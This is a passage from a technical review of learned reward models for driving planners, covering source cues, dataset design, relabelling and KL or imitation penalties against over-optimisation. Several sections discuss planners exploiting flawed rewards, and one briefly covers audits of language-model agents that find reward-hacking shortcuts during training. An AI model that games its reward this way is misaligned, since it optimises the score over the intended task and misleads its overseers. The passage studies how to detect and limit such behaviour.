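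Planners that only choose among fixed trajectories don't need the replacement. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* takes all its preference data from one set of anchor trajectories, which have the same format and low-level statistics. The planner can also execute exactly what the evaluator scored, which is harder when $N$ changes the path.

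### Scoring and driving the processed trajectory

The developer also has to apply $N$ whenever the reward model scores the planner's trajectories. In the smoothing example, the generated trajectories in the training pairs had an acceleration error of 0.13 m/s². If the reward model receives raw samples with an error of 0.49 m/s², it has to extrapolate, and the planner can gain reward from arbitrary network outputs.

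Applying $N$ consistently leads to a different problem. If two trajectories become identical after processing, they get identical rewards, however differently they drive:

$$N(\tau_1) = N(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; r_\phi\big(x, N(\tau_1)\big) = r_\phi\big(x, N(\tau_2)\big)$$

A three-point average completely removes a wiggle in which the waypoints are offset sideways by a repeating +10, −10 and 0 cm, because any three neighbouring offsets add up to zero. A car that followed the raw path would have to accelerate sideways by up to 1.2 m/s² in alternating directions. GRPO doesn't push the planner towards or away from this pattern, and the pattern can appear as a side effect of other changes.

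Yao and colleagues measured how badly a planner can turn out when its reward ignores part of the driving. They trained versions of their planner with different rewards:

| Reward | No collisions | Comfort | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the human trajectory | 92.0 | 41.3 | 3.9 | 62.6 |
| PDMS | 97.9 | 98.2 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Distance and PDMS | 97.9 | 98.3 | 80.8 | 86.9 |
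| Each driving metric separately | 98.2 | 98.3 | 86.2 | 88.6 |

Extended comfort compares successive plans. The recorded trajectories are comfortable, but a path can zigzag around a recording while staying close to it, so the distance reward barely penalizes the zigzag. The collision score also fell, so roughness was not the only problem. The collapse in comfort shows that a planner trained to resemble trajectories with a good property can still lose that property.

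One remedy is to let the car drive $N(\tau)$ instead of $\tau$. The closest test of this is Zhu and colleagues' playback experiment, in which the simulated controller acts as $N$. Reinforcement learning improved both ReCogDrive planners when the car drove the controller's output, but made them worse when it drove the raw plans.

If the car drives the processed path, the safety checks have to use that path too. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the three-point average moves each waypoint 33 cm towards the inside of the bend, perhaps over the kerb. If the car drives the raw path, scoring the processed one can be just as serious an error. During steady braking at 8 m/s², the averaged waypoints lie 67 cm behind the planned ones, so the reward model would overestimate the room ahead by 67 cm.

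The other remedy is to keep the reward model on processed trajectories and add a separate penalty $c$ on the raw ones:

$$R = r_\phi\big(x, N(\tau)\big) - \lambda\,c(\tau)$$

Fan and colleagues include a trajectory's average acceleration and jerk in their reward, and Wang and colleagues include a term for curvature. An average can hide a single sharp kink, so a limit on the maximum is better for catching turns the car cannot make. Both this penalty and a source bonus can reward smoothness. The developer chooses the penalty's weight $\lambda$ and can check that the penalty never outweighs a collision, but nobody can read off the weight that a reward model has learned for looking human.

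Driving the processed path is the simpler of the two remedies if $N$ is the car's own controller, because the car already does that. If $N$ is a smoothing filter or a vocabulary, keeping the penalty seems safer to me unless the car actually drives the processed path.

### Making both trajectories from one recording

A developer can build both trajectories from one source instead of cleaning up two. *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) does this for walking and wheeled robots.

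They start from recordings of robots that people steered by remote control. For each camera image they prepare four candidates: the recorded trajectory, two copies of it rotated clockwise and counterclockwise, and a longer or shorter variant placed on the side that an annotator said the robot should favour. Annotators then see two candidates at a time, drawn over the image, and pick the safer or more appropriate one. This produced more than 1.1 million comparisons. The recorded trajectory is not preferred by default, and annotators sometimes choose an alternative.

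Rotation is a good way to avoid source cues because it turns every displacement by the same angle without changing its length. The copy therefore has the same speeds, accelerations, jerk and curvature as the original, including any trace of the operator's unsteady hand on the joystick. A reward model cannot use any of these to tell the two apart.

One cue remains because a recording normally starts in the direction the vehicle is facing, whereas a rotated copy starts at an angle to it. For a car at 10 m/s, a 6° rotation shifts the half-second waypoint 52 cm to the side. A developer could let the rotation grow from zero over the first second, but that would change the curvature, which the plain rotation preserves.

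Yao and colleagues use a similar construction inside their driving planner, rotating promising trajectories by up to 6° and stretching or shrinking them by up to 8% to create candidates for further refinement. This gave an EPDMS of 88.6, compared with 84.9 when they added random noise to the waypoints instead. Most of the visible gain came from staying on the road (97.3 compared with 93.3), while the comfort scores hardly differed. Candidates that keep their shape are evidently useful for planning, but the result provides little evidence about source cues.

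Seneviratne and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on their comparisons, and it agreed with people on 83.0% of held-out pairs. They then froze it and adjusted three navigation models to raise its score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's trajectory. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate the candidate that won the most comparisons. A four-legged robot tested every version in three settings with pedestrians and obstacles, for 45 runs per training method:

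| Training | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions or interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recording | 20% | 0.96 |
| Imitating the preferred candidate | 49% | 0.53 |
| Raising the learned reward | 56% | 0.21 |

The learned reward clearly did not ruin the robot's navigation. The experiments include no reward model trained on mixed pairs, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from building each pair from one recording.

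The method also trains the reward model on recordings and their rotated copies, but during reinforcement learning the model scores trajectories that a navigation model generated. A recording and its rotated copies are equally rough, so the reward model never learned whether to reward or penalize roughness, and its score for a rough trajectory depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The training method passes the reward's gradient directly to the waypoints, which is an efficient way to find extrapolation errors, although the distance penalty limits how far the search can go.

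For cars, the larger limitation is probably the choice of alternative trajectories. Rotating a recording changes where the vehicle goes but not when it slows down, and a longer or shorter variant changes the timing only crudely. Many of the hardest decisions in traffic are about timing, such as whether to brake now for a pedestrian who may step off the kerb. Training a reward model requires good and bad examples of those decisions, and processing the existing pairs cannot supply them.

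## Training the reward model on a wider range of trajectories

A developer can also keep the differences between human and generated trajectories and change the reward model's training examples instead. If both sources include good and bad driving in similar proportions, a trajectory's source no longer helps predict its label. Training on planners' output also reduces how much the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores similar output during reinforcement learning. Several driving projects have widened their training data, mostly to get better scores in general, but none appears to have measured how much this weakened a trajectory's source as a cue.

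### What the mix has to achieve

Suppose human trajectories win 800 of 1,000 mixed pairs and the network cannot judge quality at all. The source bonus in the two-term reward $aq + bs$ is then $b = \ln(800/200) = 1.39$. Reducing it to zero takes 600 more mixed pairs in which the human trajectory loses. Recordings of bad driving are scarce, so developers usually have to make these losing trajectories by altering good recordings.

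The balance also has to hold within each type of scene the network can recognise. If human trajectories are preferred in 90% of pairs at junctions and 10% on open roads, with equal numbers of pairs from each, the overall share is 50%. A network that receives the scene as input can still learn a bonus of 2.20 for human trajectories at junctions and a penalty of 2.20 for them on open roads.

Most of the reward models below learn from single trajectories instead of pairs. They predict a score that a simulator has calculated by rule. If such a network can't judge the driving, its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average score of each source, so the bonus is

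$$b = \bar y_{\text{human}} - \bar y_{\text{generated}}$$

When recordings average 0.95 and planner samples average 0.75, trajectories that look human score 0.20 higher on average. Adding an equal number of altered recordings that average 0.55 lowers the combined average for recordings to 0.75, which removes this bonus if the network can't tell the altered recordings from the originals.

### DriveReward

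Chen and colleagues came closest to applying this remedy deliberately when they built the training data for DriveReward. They collected candidate trajectories for NAVSIM scenes from three sources: the recordings themselves, a bank of stored trajectories, and planners. Software searched the bank for trajectories that suited the car's current motion. The team included the planners' trajectories to reduce the gap between human and algorithmic trajectories.

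Every candidate trajectory received scores on the same seven measures, whatever its source. A simulator computed the five parts of PDMS. The command-following score was 1 if the trajectory's endpoint was within a set lateral distance of the recorded trajectory's endpoint, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a vision-language model, scored legality from the camera image with the trajectory drawn on it. It gave 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for neither.

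Command following is a weak point in this design. The recorded trajectory is the reference for this score, so it always scores 1, while about 30% of all trajectories in the dataset score 0. Adding more planner output cannot change the recorded trajectory's score.

DriveReward itself is a vision-language model with one billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it gives the scores. Chen and colleagues tested it on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test scenes:

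| Model | Collisions | Drivable area | Command following | Legality | Mean error in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result in each column from general models (2 to 8 billion parameters) | 64.2% | 63.9% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 0.55 |
| Same base model as DriveReward, fine-tuned on the dataset | 72.2% | 75.6% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 0.34 |
| DriveReward | 80.6% | 81.2% | 99.9% | 97.6% | 0.23 |

These figures measure agreement with the automatic labels, not with human judgements. DriveReward gets about one collision judgement in five wrong. Legal violations are rare in the training data, and if they are equally rare in the test set, a model that always output "legal" would also score well in that column.

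The near-perfect result on command following is harder to interpret. The model receives the navigation command but not the recorded endpoint that determines the label. Wrong turns may be easy to detect, or the model may have learned features that reveal a trajectory's source. Separate accuracy figures for each source would help distinguish between these explanations.

The team then used the PDMS predicted by DriveReward as a reward for reinforcement learning, which raised the actual PDMS of three planners on NAVSIM by 1.2 to 1.6 points. For two of these planners, the paper also reports results with the rule-based reward. The smaller planner improved from 80.8 to 82.2 with the learned reward and to 83.3 with the rule-based reward. The larger one improved from 85.6 to 86.8 and 87.9, respectively. For both planners, the gain from the learned reward was about half the gain from the rule-based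 reward.

A harder test used the Bench2Drive simulator, from which DriveReward had no training data:

| Reward in reinforcement learning | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-based PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDMS plus DriveReward's command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

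The learned reward raised the driving score about three-quarters as much as the rule-based reward did, in closed loop and in an unfamiliar simulator. This is good evidence that a learned reward with varied training data can be useful. Comfort fell sharply under both rewards, and further under the rule-based one, so errors in the learned reward are unlikely to be the main cause. PDMS includes a comfort term, but Chen and colleagues report that it is 1 for nearly every trajectory in their data, so it does little to favor smooth driving.

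DriveReward did much worse at choosing among trajectories from a single planner. AdaThinkDrive, a planner built on a vision-language model, produced four trajectories per scene in independent runs. A single run scored a PDMS of 90.3, and choosing with DriveReward raised this to 90.5. A perfect selector would have reached 93.0, so DriveReward gained 0.2 of a possible 2.7 points. The trajectories it chose scored better on progress (87.1 compared with 84.4) but slightly worse on collisions, drivable area and time to collision.

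This result matters for GRPO, which also compares trajectories from one planner in one scene. Training gained more than selection did, possibly because reinforcement learning can average a weak signal over many scenes, while a selector has to be right in each one.

The ablations removed the general driving pre-training, the written reasoning and a module for 3D geometry. Removing the reasoning had the largest effect, lowering collision accuracy from 80.6% to 71.3%. No version of the model was trained without the planners' trajectories, so their contribution, including any effect on the gap between human and generated trajectories, is unknown.

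### Scoring the same trajectories in many scenes

Scoring a fixed vocabulary of trajectories in every scene is a simple way to keep a trajectory's shape from predicting its score. The same trajectory can be safe on an empty road and cause a collision behind a stopped lorry, so across thousands of scenes it receives both high and low scores, and the reward model has to use the scene to predict them.

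*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for GTRS, which won the NAVSIM v2 challenge. The team trained a scorer on a vocabulary of 16,384 trajectories and randomly dropped half of them from each batch. They expected that varying the candidates this way would help the scorer handle trajectories it hadn't been trained on. When the car drives, a diffusion planner adds 100 new proposals to a vocabulary of 8,192, and the scorer never trains on such proposals.

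The tests used Navhard, a set of difficult scenes with partly synthetic camera images:

| Candidates | Choice | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 diffusion proposals | Random | 25.6 |
| 100 diffusion proposals | Scorer | 36.7 |
| 16,384 vocabulary trajectories | Scorer | 39.7 |
| Proposals and 16,384 vocabulary trajectories | Scorer | 40.8 |
| Proposals and 8,192 vocabulary trajectories | Scorer | 42.0 |
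| Same candidates, vocabulary dropout in training | Scorer | 43.4 |

The gain from 25.6 to 36.7 shows that a scorer trained only on vocabulary trajectories can rank generated ones usefully. The paper gives no result for a perfect selector, so it is unclear how close the scorer comes to the best possible choice. Dropout added 1.4 points.

This seems to conflict with the TOAD experiments, in which searching with vocabulary-trained scorers made driving worse. The results probably differ because GTRS only ranks proposals that a planner generated without using the score, whereas a search favors trajectories that the scorer overrates. Reinforcement learning is more like the search. A vocabulary also contains no diffusion jitter, so training on it does not determine how the scorer responds to jitter.

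*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model trained on a vocabulary of trajectories for reinforcement learning. The reward model works from the output of a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop if the car follows a given trajectory. When a world model is trained on near-expert driving, its predictions become unrealistic for trajectories that stray too far from such driving. The team therefore kept only vocabulary trajectories that end within 10 m lengthwise, 5 m sideways and 20° of the human one. They sorted these by sideways distance and took 256 at even intervals, so that the reward model would train on both small and large deviations.

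A simulator scored each of the 256 trajectories at eight moments, half a second apart, so the reward model could learn when a trajectory goes wrong as well as whether it does. The planner's EPDMS rose from 85.1 to 87.7 after reinforcement learning. It still reached 87.5 when the reward model was trained on only 20% of its data, so more data of the same kind added little.

During reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues also took the trajectories to be scored from the vocabulary, choosing ones close to the planner's own output. When they replaced this step with two methods that add random noise, the final score dropped to 86.6 and 87.0. They attribute the drop to jagged trajectories, which they say increase both the world model's mistakes and the reward model's bias. This explanation is plausible and fits the idea that a reward model trained on smooth trajectories becomes unreliable on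 rough ones, but it is unconfirmed because the experiment measured only the resulting planners.

### Making bad trajectories from good ones

A trajectory vocabulary covers the range of driving coarsely, and many of its entries are obviously wrong in any given scene. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that enlarging the vocabulary mostly adds more of these entries, while increasing the work of labelling and scoring. They instead generated trajectories near the point where driving becomes unsafe, by shifting the recorded human trajectory in small steps.

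One set of copies moves sideways towards the edge of the road. Waypoint $i$ of the recording $\tau_h$ moves by

$$\tau_\delta[i] = \tau_h[i] + \delta\,w(s_i)\,n, \qquad w(s) = \bar s^2(3 - 2\bar s)$$

where $n$ is a sideways direction, $\delta$ is the size of the shift, $s_i$ is the distance along the path and $\bar s$ is that distance divided by 10 m, up to a maximum of 1. The shift grows smoothly from zero at the car to its full size after 10 m. With $\delta$ = 40 cm, a waypoint 5 m ahead moves 20 cm. The other set moves the car further along its own path, towards the vehicle in front.

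Each set has one near miss and three violations of increasing severity. For example, the copies behind another vehicle are designed to leave a gap of 50 cm or to overlap the vehicle by 20, 60 or 100 cm. A simulator finds the smallest shift that produces the intended result, because the controller would cancel some small shifts. The copies are never longer than the planner's longest proposal, which removes one easy way to tell copies from proposals.

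Li, Zhang and colleagues attached scorers to two frozen planners. A control group of scorers trained on the same number of extra trajectories, generated at random:

| Training data for the scorer | EPDMS, DiffusionDrive | EPDMS, MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| No separate scorer | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Planner's own proposals | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| Proposals and random trajectories | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| Proposals and shifted recordings | 90.05 | 90.41 |
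| Perfect choice among proposals | 95.87 | 94.33 |

The shifted recordings helped more than random ones, so the choice of extra examples matters, not just their number. The gains were small, closing only about 6% of the remaining gap to a perfect choice. For MeanFuser, the share of scenes in which the scorer picked a trajectory that broke a basic rule fell from 3.70% to 3.35%. Progress and lane keeping got slightly worse for both planners.

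The method could reduce reliance on source cues because the shifted copies keep much of the recording's fine detail, which gives the reward model examples of bad driving that looks human. But as the paper describes it, the training pool combines these copies with the planner's proposals and leaves out the original recordings. Three of the four copies in each set break a rule, while most proposals pass. Looking human therefore predicts failure, and the reward model could learn to penalize human-looking trajectories instead of favoring them. This doesn't affect the ranking when the model only compares one planner's proposals, because a uniform penalty leaves their order unchanged. A developer who wants to score both human and generated trajectories would need to add the original recordings and more near misses to the training pool.

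In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) collected bad examples from inside the planner by saving the trajectory at every denoising step, and they scored each one with the NAVSIM rules. They also added clusters of human driving, in sets of 32 to 8,192, and started the car from several poses in each scene.

These additions probably have opposite effects on how much the reward model relies on source cues. Half-denoised trajectories are rough and mostly bad, so including them trains the reward model to penalize roughness even where it doesn't affect the ride. Changing the car's starting pose can change a trajectory's score without changing its texture, so texture becomes less useful for predicting the score. Jiang and colleagues did not test the additions separately.

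On the real-image part of Navhard, reinforcement learning with this reward model raised EPDMS only from 74.4 to 74.9. Progress rose from 83.9 to 96.2, while the collision score fell from 98.3 to 96.9 and the drivable-area score from 92.4 to 91.3. The planner had learned to raise the easier part of the score, even though the reward model's training data was varied. It is unclear whether the learned reward or the rules it copied caused this.

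### Relabelling the planner's current output

All of these datasets stay fixed while the planner changes. Reinforcement learning can move the planner towards trajectories that none of the datasets contains, as happened when GRPO nearly doubled ReCogDrive's rate of impossible turns. To keep the data up to date, the developer can train the planner for a while, sample trajectories from it, have them labelled, retrain the reward model and repeat. If the planner has moved towards trajectories that the reward model scores too highly, its samples cluster around them, so the next round of labels covers the trajectories that the reward model gets wrong.

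The new labels have to be based on the quality of the driving. In the earlier example with roughness $x$, recordings averaged 0.4 and generated trajectories 0.6, and always preferring the recording led to a reward of $10 - 20x$. Suppose the planner has since smoothed its output to an average of 0.2. If the developer again marks every recording as the winner and retrains on the new pairs alone, the ideal reward becomes $20x - 6$, which rewards roughness. The planner could alternate between being smoother and rougher than human drivers without driving any better. If raters compare the driving instead, smooth trajectories sometimes lose, and the bonus for smoothness shrinks.

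The idea is older than its use in driving. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people label the behaviour of the model in training. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed looking for the reward model's errors before any trained system exploits them. Their method, ReQueST, searches for trajectories worth labelling:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

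Here $p(\tau)$ measures how realistic a trajectory is, $\lambda$ sets how much realism matters, and $J$ is one of four goals. ReQueST looks for trajectories with the highest predicted reward, to expose reward hacking, and for those with the lowest, to collect unsafe examples. The other two goals are to find trajectories on which several reward models disagree and trajectories unlike any labelled so far.

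In a simple navigation task, the ReQueST agent never entered the trap, whereas agents whose reward models learned only from their own behaviour failed 75% of the time. The task favoured ReQueST, because the training runs started far from the trap and rarely came near it. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing video game, where training and test conditions were the same. All the labels came from simulated users with access to the true reward.

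Reddy and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ depended on the task. Unrealistic trajectories were essential for navigation, but fully realistic ones worked best in the racing game. Road driving is probably closer to the racing game. Without a realism term, a search for high rewards could return paths with centimetre-scale patterns that no rater could judge by eye.

Among driving methods, *RAD-2* is the closest to repeated relabelling. A diffusion planner proposes 32 trajectories at a time, a discriminator scores them, and the car drives one of them for several steps in simulation. The discriminator then learns from a reward based on how close the car came to a collision and whether it covered 105% to 110% of the recorded progress. The discriminator trains on every new batch of drives, while the planner is updated after every eight batches.

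| Training after imitation | Collision rate | Scenes with full progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| Planner only | 40.3% | 52.7% |
| Discriminator only | 33.7% | 72.8% |
| Both, in alternation | 23.4% | 73.6% |

Collisions are so common because the test scenes were selected for their difficulty, with separate sets for collisions and progress. Alternating between training the planner and the discriminator also worked better than training the planner first and the discriminator afterwards. The experiments didn't include a discriminator that stays frozen while the planner continues to change, so the results don't isolate the benefit of fresh labels.

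*RAD-2* also gives the planner little opportunity to exploit the discriminator, because the planner learns to imitate corrected versions of its own trajectories rather than to raise the discriminator's score. The corrected trajectories cover less distance when a collision was near, and more when the car was too slow and the road was clear. Training a planner with GRPO directly on the discriminator's score would be a harder test of fresh labels.

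In robotics, *VLAW* (2026) fine-tunes a world model on a policy's own attempts, including many failures, and the updated model predicts both success and failure better. This result is about predicting outcomes, not rewards, but the benefit of including the current policy's mistakes is similar.

Language-model developers also check for new exploits during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) regularly audited its agents' behaviour because a model may find shortcuts as it trains that earlier screening missed. It set the reward of every confirmed case to zero before computing the advantages. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of the total, but that figure excludes any exploits the audits missed.

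Setting a discovered exploit's reward to zero in this way leaves the source bonus in place for the other samples. In the parked-van example, the learned rewards were 2.24, 2.46, 2.68 and 2.90, with the narrowest pass scoring highest. If an audit finds that pass and its reward is set to zero, the advantages become +0.37, +0.57, +0.78 and −1.71. The update then makes the narrowest pass less likely, but it still reinforces the second narrowest more strongly than the widest.

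In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a separate language model searches for exploits among the responses that training is currently reinforcing. It turns them into penalties for later rounds, and another step removes penalties that no longer apply. A driving developer could similarly add written rules, such as a penalty for keeping a steady speed towards a stopped vehicle, but someone would first have to notice that behaviour.

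### Cost, coverage and labels

The six driving projects differ widely in what they cover and how much computing they need:

| Project | Trajectories in training | Source of labels | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (DriveReward) | Recordings, stored trajectories, planner output | Rules, and Qwen3.5 for legality | 32 H20 GPUs |
| Li, Yao and colleagues (GTRS) | 16,384 vocabulary trajectories | Rules | 24 A100 GPUs |
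| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Planner output and shifted recordings | Rules | 50 minutes on one RTX 5090 GPU |
| Yang and colleagues (DreamerAD) | 256 vocabulary trajectories near the human one | Rules | About a week on 32 H20 GPUs |
| Jiang and colleagues (IRL-VLA) | Driving clusters, denoising steps, several starting poses | Rules | 8 A100 GPUs |
| *RAD-2* | Current planner's closed-loop driving | Rules on collisions and progress | 20,000 clips for repeated simulation |

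The effort figures are only a rough guide, since some include large image networks, while Li, Zhang and colleagues reuse one from a frozen planner. Their method clearly takes the least effort to add to an existing planner. GTRS covers the widest range of manoeuvres, and only *RAD-2* follows the planner as it changes.

None of the six learned from human preferences. Rules make it practical to score a wide range of trajectories, and they mostly give identical driving the same score whatever its source. But a reward model trained on those scores misses what the rules miss. The supplementary material to *IRL-VLA* lists this as a limitation, because rules may not capture human comfort and social norms. PDMS, for example, does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane, so training on it does not teach a reward model to do so.

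It is unrealistic to have people label this many trajectories. If each judgement takes ten seconds, scoring 256 trajectories for one scene takes 43 minutes, and scoring 16,384 takes almost two days without a break. Each round of relabelling adds more hours. A workable compromise might be to score most trajectories with rules and ask raters to compare only pairs of current planner samples that the rules score equally. Like the generated pairs in Gen-Drive, these pairs would not teach the reward model to favour human trajectories, and raters would spend their time on differences that the rules miss.

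## Limiting how far the planner can chase the reward

Even a reward model trained on a wide range of trajectories will make mistakes, so developers also limit how far the planner can exploit them. They penalise the planner for moving away from its original behaviour, keep some imitation in its training, or add rules to the reward. Some developers instead drop the separate reward model and train the planner directly on preference pairs.

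### Penalties for leaving the original planner

The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the measure that Gao and colleagues used to track over-optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective. The planner $\pi_\theta$ earns reward but pays for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the original planner:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,\tau)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

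The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each trajectory by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)\; e^{\,r_\phi(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

In the parked-van example, the learned reward ranked the narrowest pass highest, while true quality ranked the widest pass highest. If the original planner chooses each of the four passes equally often, the formula gives these shares after training:

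| $\beta$ | Narrowest pass, trained on the learned reward | Widest pass, trained on true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 99% |

The penalty slows good and bad changes alike, so a $\beta$ large enough to stop the planner from exploiting the flawed reward also prevents it from learning much from a correct one.

The penalty is more useful against extrapolation. In the earlier roughness example, the planner started at an average of 0.6 and the learned reward was $10 - 20x$. If training shifts the planner's average roughness to $m$ and leaves the spread at 0.1, the KL divergence is $(0.6-m)^2/0.02$, and the objective is highest at

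$$m = 0.6 - \frac{0.2}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the planner's roughness settles at 0.4, the human level. With $\beta = 1/3$, it falls to 0, far outside the training data. In general, if the reward is $\ln(d_H/d_G)$ and the original planner produces $d_G$, the ideal solution at $\beta = 1$ is exactly $d_H$, so training against a pure source detector amounts to imitation. A smaller $\beta$ makes the planner overshoot the human distribution.

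In driving, $\beta$ can be much smaller than 1. Lu and colleagues use 0.002, although GRPO first divides rewards by their standard deviation, so this value is not directly comparable with those used on unscaled rewards. They estimate the divergence for each trajectory as $e^{\Delta} - \Delta - 1$, where $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio of its original probability to its current one. The penalty for a trajectory that has become ten times as likely is therefore about 0.003, which is very small compared with a typical advantage of about 1.

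This weak penalty did not prevent overfitting. In one run, all sixteen samples for a scene came from one predicted manoeuvre type. The training score kept rising, reaching 8.16, while the score on held-out scenes fell from its peak of 7.86. With the same penalty, drawing two samples from each of eight manoeuvre types raised the held-out peak to 8.21.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty in *MAGNIFIED*. Their planner is a five-billion-parameter language model that writes waypoints as text, and their reward penalised overlaps with other road users. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of scenarios with an overlap from 10.10% to 8.76% with a KL weight of 0.1, but only to 9.76% with no KL penalty. Weights above and below 0.1 also did worse. The experiment is good evidence for a moderate penalty, but not for the penalty's effect on source cues, because the reward was a formula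 and the team added the penalty to preserve the output format and prevent forgetting.

Work outside driving has looked for ways to reduce the trade-off. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) says that a strong penalty slows learning, and adjusts the penalty's strength for each sample according to the reward. For language models, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces the frozen reference with the current model. This worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakens over time. But these resets remove the limit on how far the model can move in total, so a driving developer would want to run closed-loop tests before each one.

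Each random denoising step in a diffusion planner samples from a normal distribution. When two such distributions have the same spread $\sigma_k$, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_k^2$. *SimWAM* (2026) similarly keeps the means of a driving planner's denoising steps close to those of the frozen imitation planner. It gives the lengthwise coordinate a weight of 0.2 and the other two a weight of 1, so the planner can change its speed more easily than its path. This should limit sideways jitter, but it puts the weakest restraint on speed errors, such as the fast openings that Zhu and colleagues found.

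### Keeping some imitation in the training

Li and colleagues restrain their planner, TrajHF, with an imitation loss instead. They sample trajectories from the frozen original planner and train the new planner to keep producing them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\big]$$

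BC stands for behaviour cloning, another name for imitation. For a diffusion planner, the logarithm is a sum over the denoising steps.

This imitation loss equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Suppose the original planner produces some strange path once in a million samples, and after training it produces that path half the time. The usual penalty rises by 6.2, but the imitation loss rises by only 0.69. If the planner instead starts with two equally common manoeuvres and ends up producing one of them only once in a million samples, the usual penalty rises by 0.69 and the imitation loss by 6.2. An imitation loss is therefore good at preserving variety but much less effective at keeping the planner away from strange paths that the reward model overrates.

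The TrajHF experiments fit the first half of this argument. Li and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and tested the planner on scenes in which people had driven assertively:

| $\alpha$ | Average distance from the recording (m) | Same, for the closest sample (m) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.360 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.337 |
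| 0.001 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.255 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.249 |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the planner achieved about 85% of the best reduction in average distance and lost no diversity. The main results on driving style used $\alpha = 0.001$, which moved the average slightly closer to the recordings but considerably reduced diversity.

*Apollo World* (2026) uses both kinds of restraint, combining a KL penalty (weight 0.3) with two imitation losses, one on the model's actions (0.5) and one on the states it reaches (0.1). It also freezes the networks that encode the scene, so reinforcement learning can change only the decoder and the parts that produce actions.

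### Rewarding closeness to a human trajectory

TrajHF has no learned reward that a planner could exploit. No network learns from preference pairs, so the pairs cannot introduce a cue to whether a trajectory was generated or human. Its reward for staying close to the recorded trajectory gives equal weight to the average distance and the distance at the last waypoint.

On 199 clips, annotators judged the planner trained with this reward better than or tied with the original in 75% of comparisons, versus 65% for ordinary imitation of the same clips. They judged whether the trajectory matched the requested assertive style, not whether it was the best way to drive.

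The reward wrongly treats every difference from the recording as an error. Suppose the recorded driver passes a cyclist with a wide gap. A plan that leaves the same gap but drives 1 m/s slower ends up 4 m behind, and its weighted distance is 3.1 m. Another plan matches the recording except at four of its eight waypoints, where it passes 1 m closer to the cyclist. Its weighted distance is only 0.25 m, so it earns the higher reward. Li and colleagues recognised this problem in evaluation, where they used human judges because average and final distance did not reliably show whether a plan overtook. However, the reward still relies on those two distances.

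A distance reward also becomes less meaningful as the car moves further from the recorded trajectory. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses this reward in closed-loop simulation, where the other road users repeat their recorded motion. If the car strays too far, their motion is no longer a plausible response to it, so the simulation ends the run with a fixed penalty. This limits the reward to the range where it is meaningful, but also rules out good manoeuvres beyond that range.

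### Repairing the Rater Feedback Score

RFS allows for more than one good trajectory because it compares a plan with three rated ones. To close the two loopholes they had found in it, Lu and colleagues check the plan at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds instead of only at 3 and 5, and replace the maximum over the rated paths with a weighted sum at each time:

$$\tilde R = \sum_p w_p\, y_p\, d_p, \qquad w_p = \frac{e^{\eta y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\eta y_q}}$$

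Here $y_p$ is the rating of path $p$, and $d_p$ is 1 if the plan lies inside that path's box and shrinks outside it. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner cannot alter them by changing its plan. A larger $\eta$ puts more of the weight on the highest-rated path.

If three widely separated paths are rated 9, 7 and 5, matching the second-best path earns 78% as much as matching the best under the original formula. With $\eta = 0.3$, the second-best path scores 2.1 and the best scores 4.9, so matching the second-best earns only 43% as much and the planner's incentive to settle for it is weaker.

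The table shows each version's highest score on 100 held-out driving sequences, always measured with the standard RFS. The planner started at about 7.7.

| Reward in training | Highest held-out RFS |
|---|---|
| Standard RFS | 7.990 |
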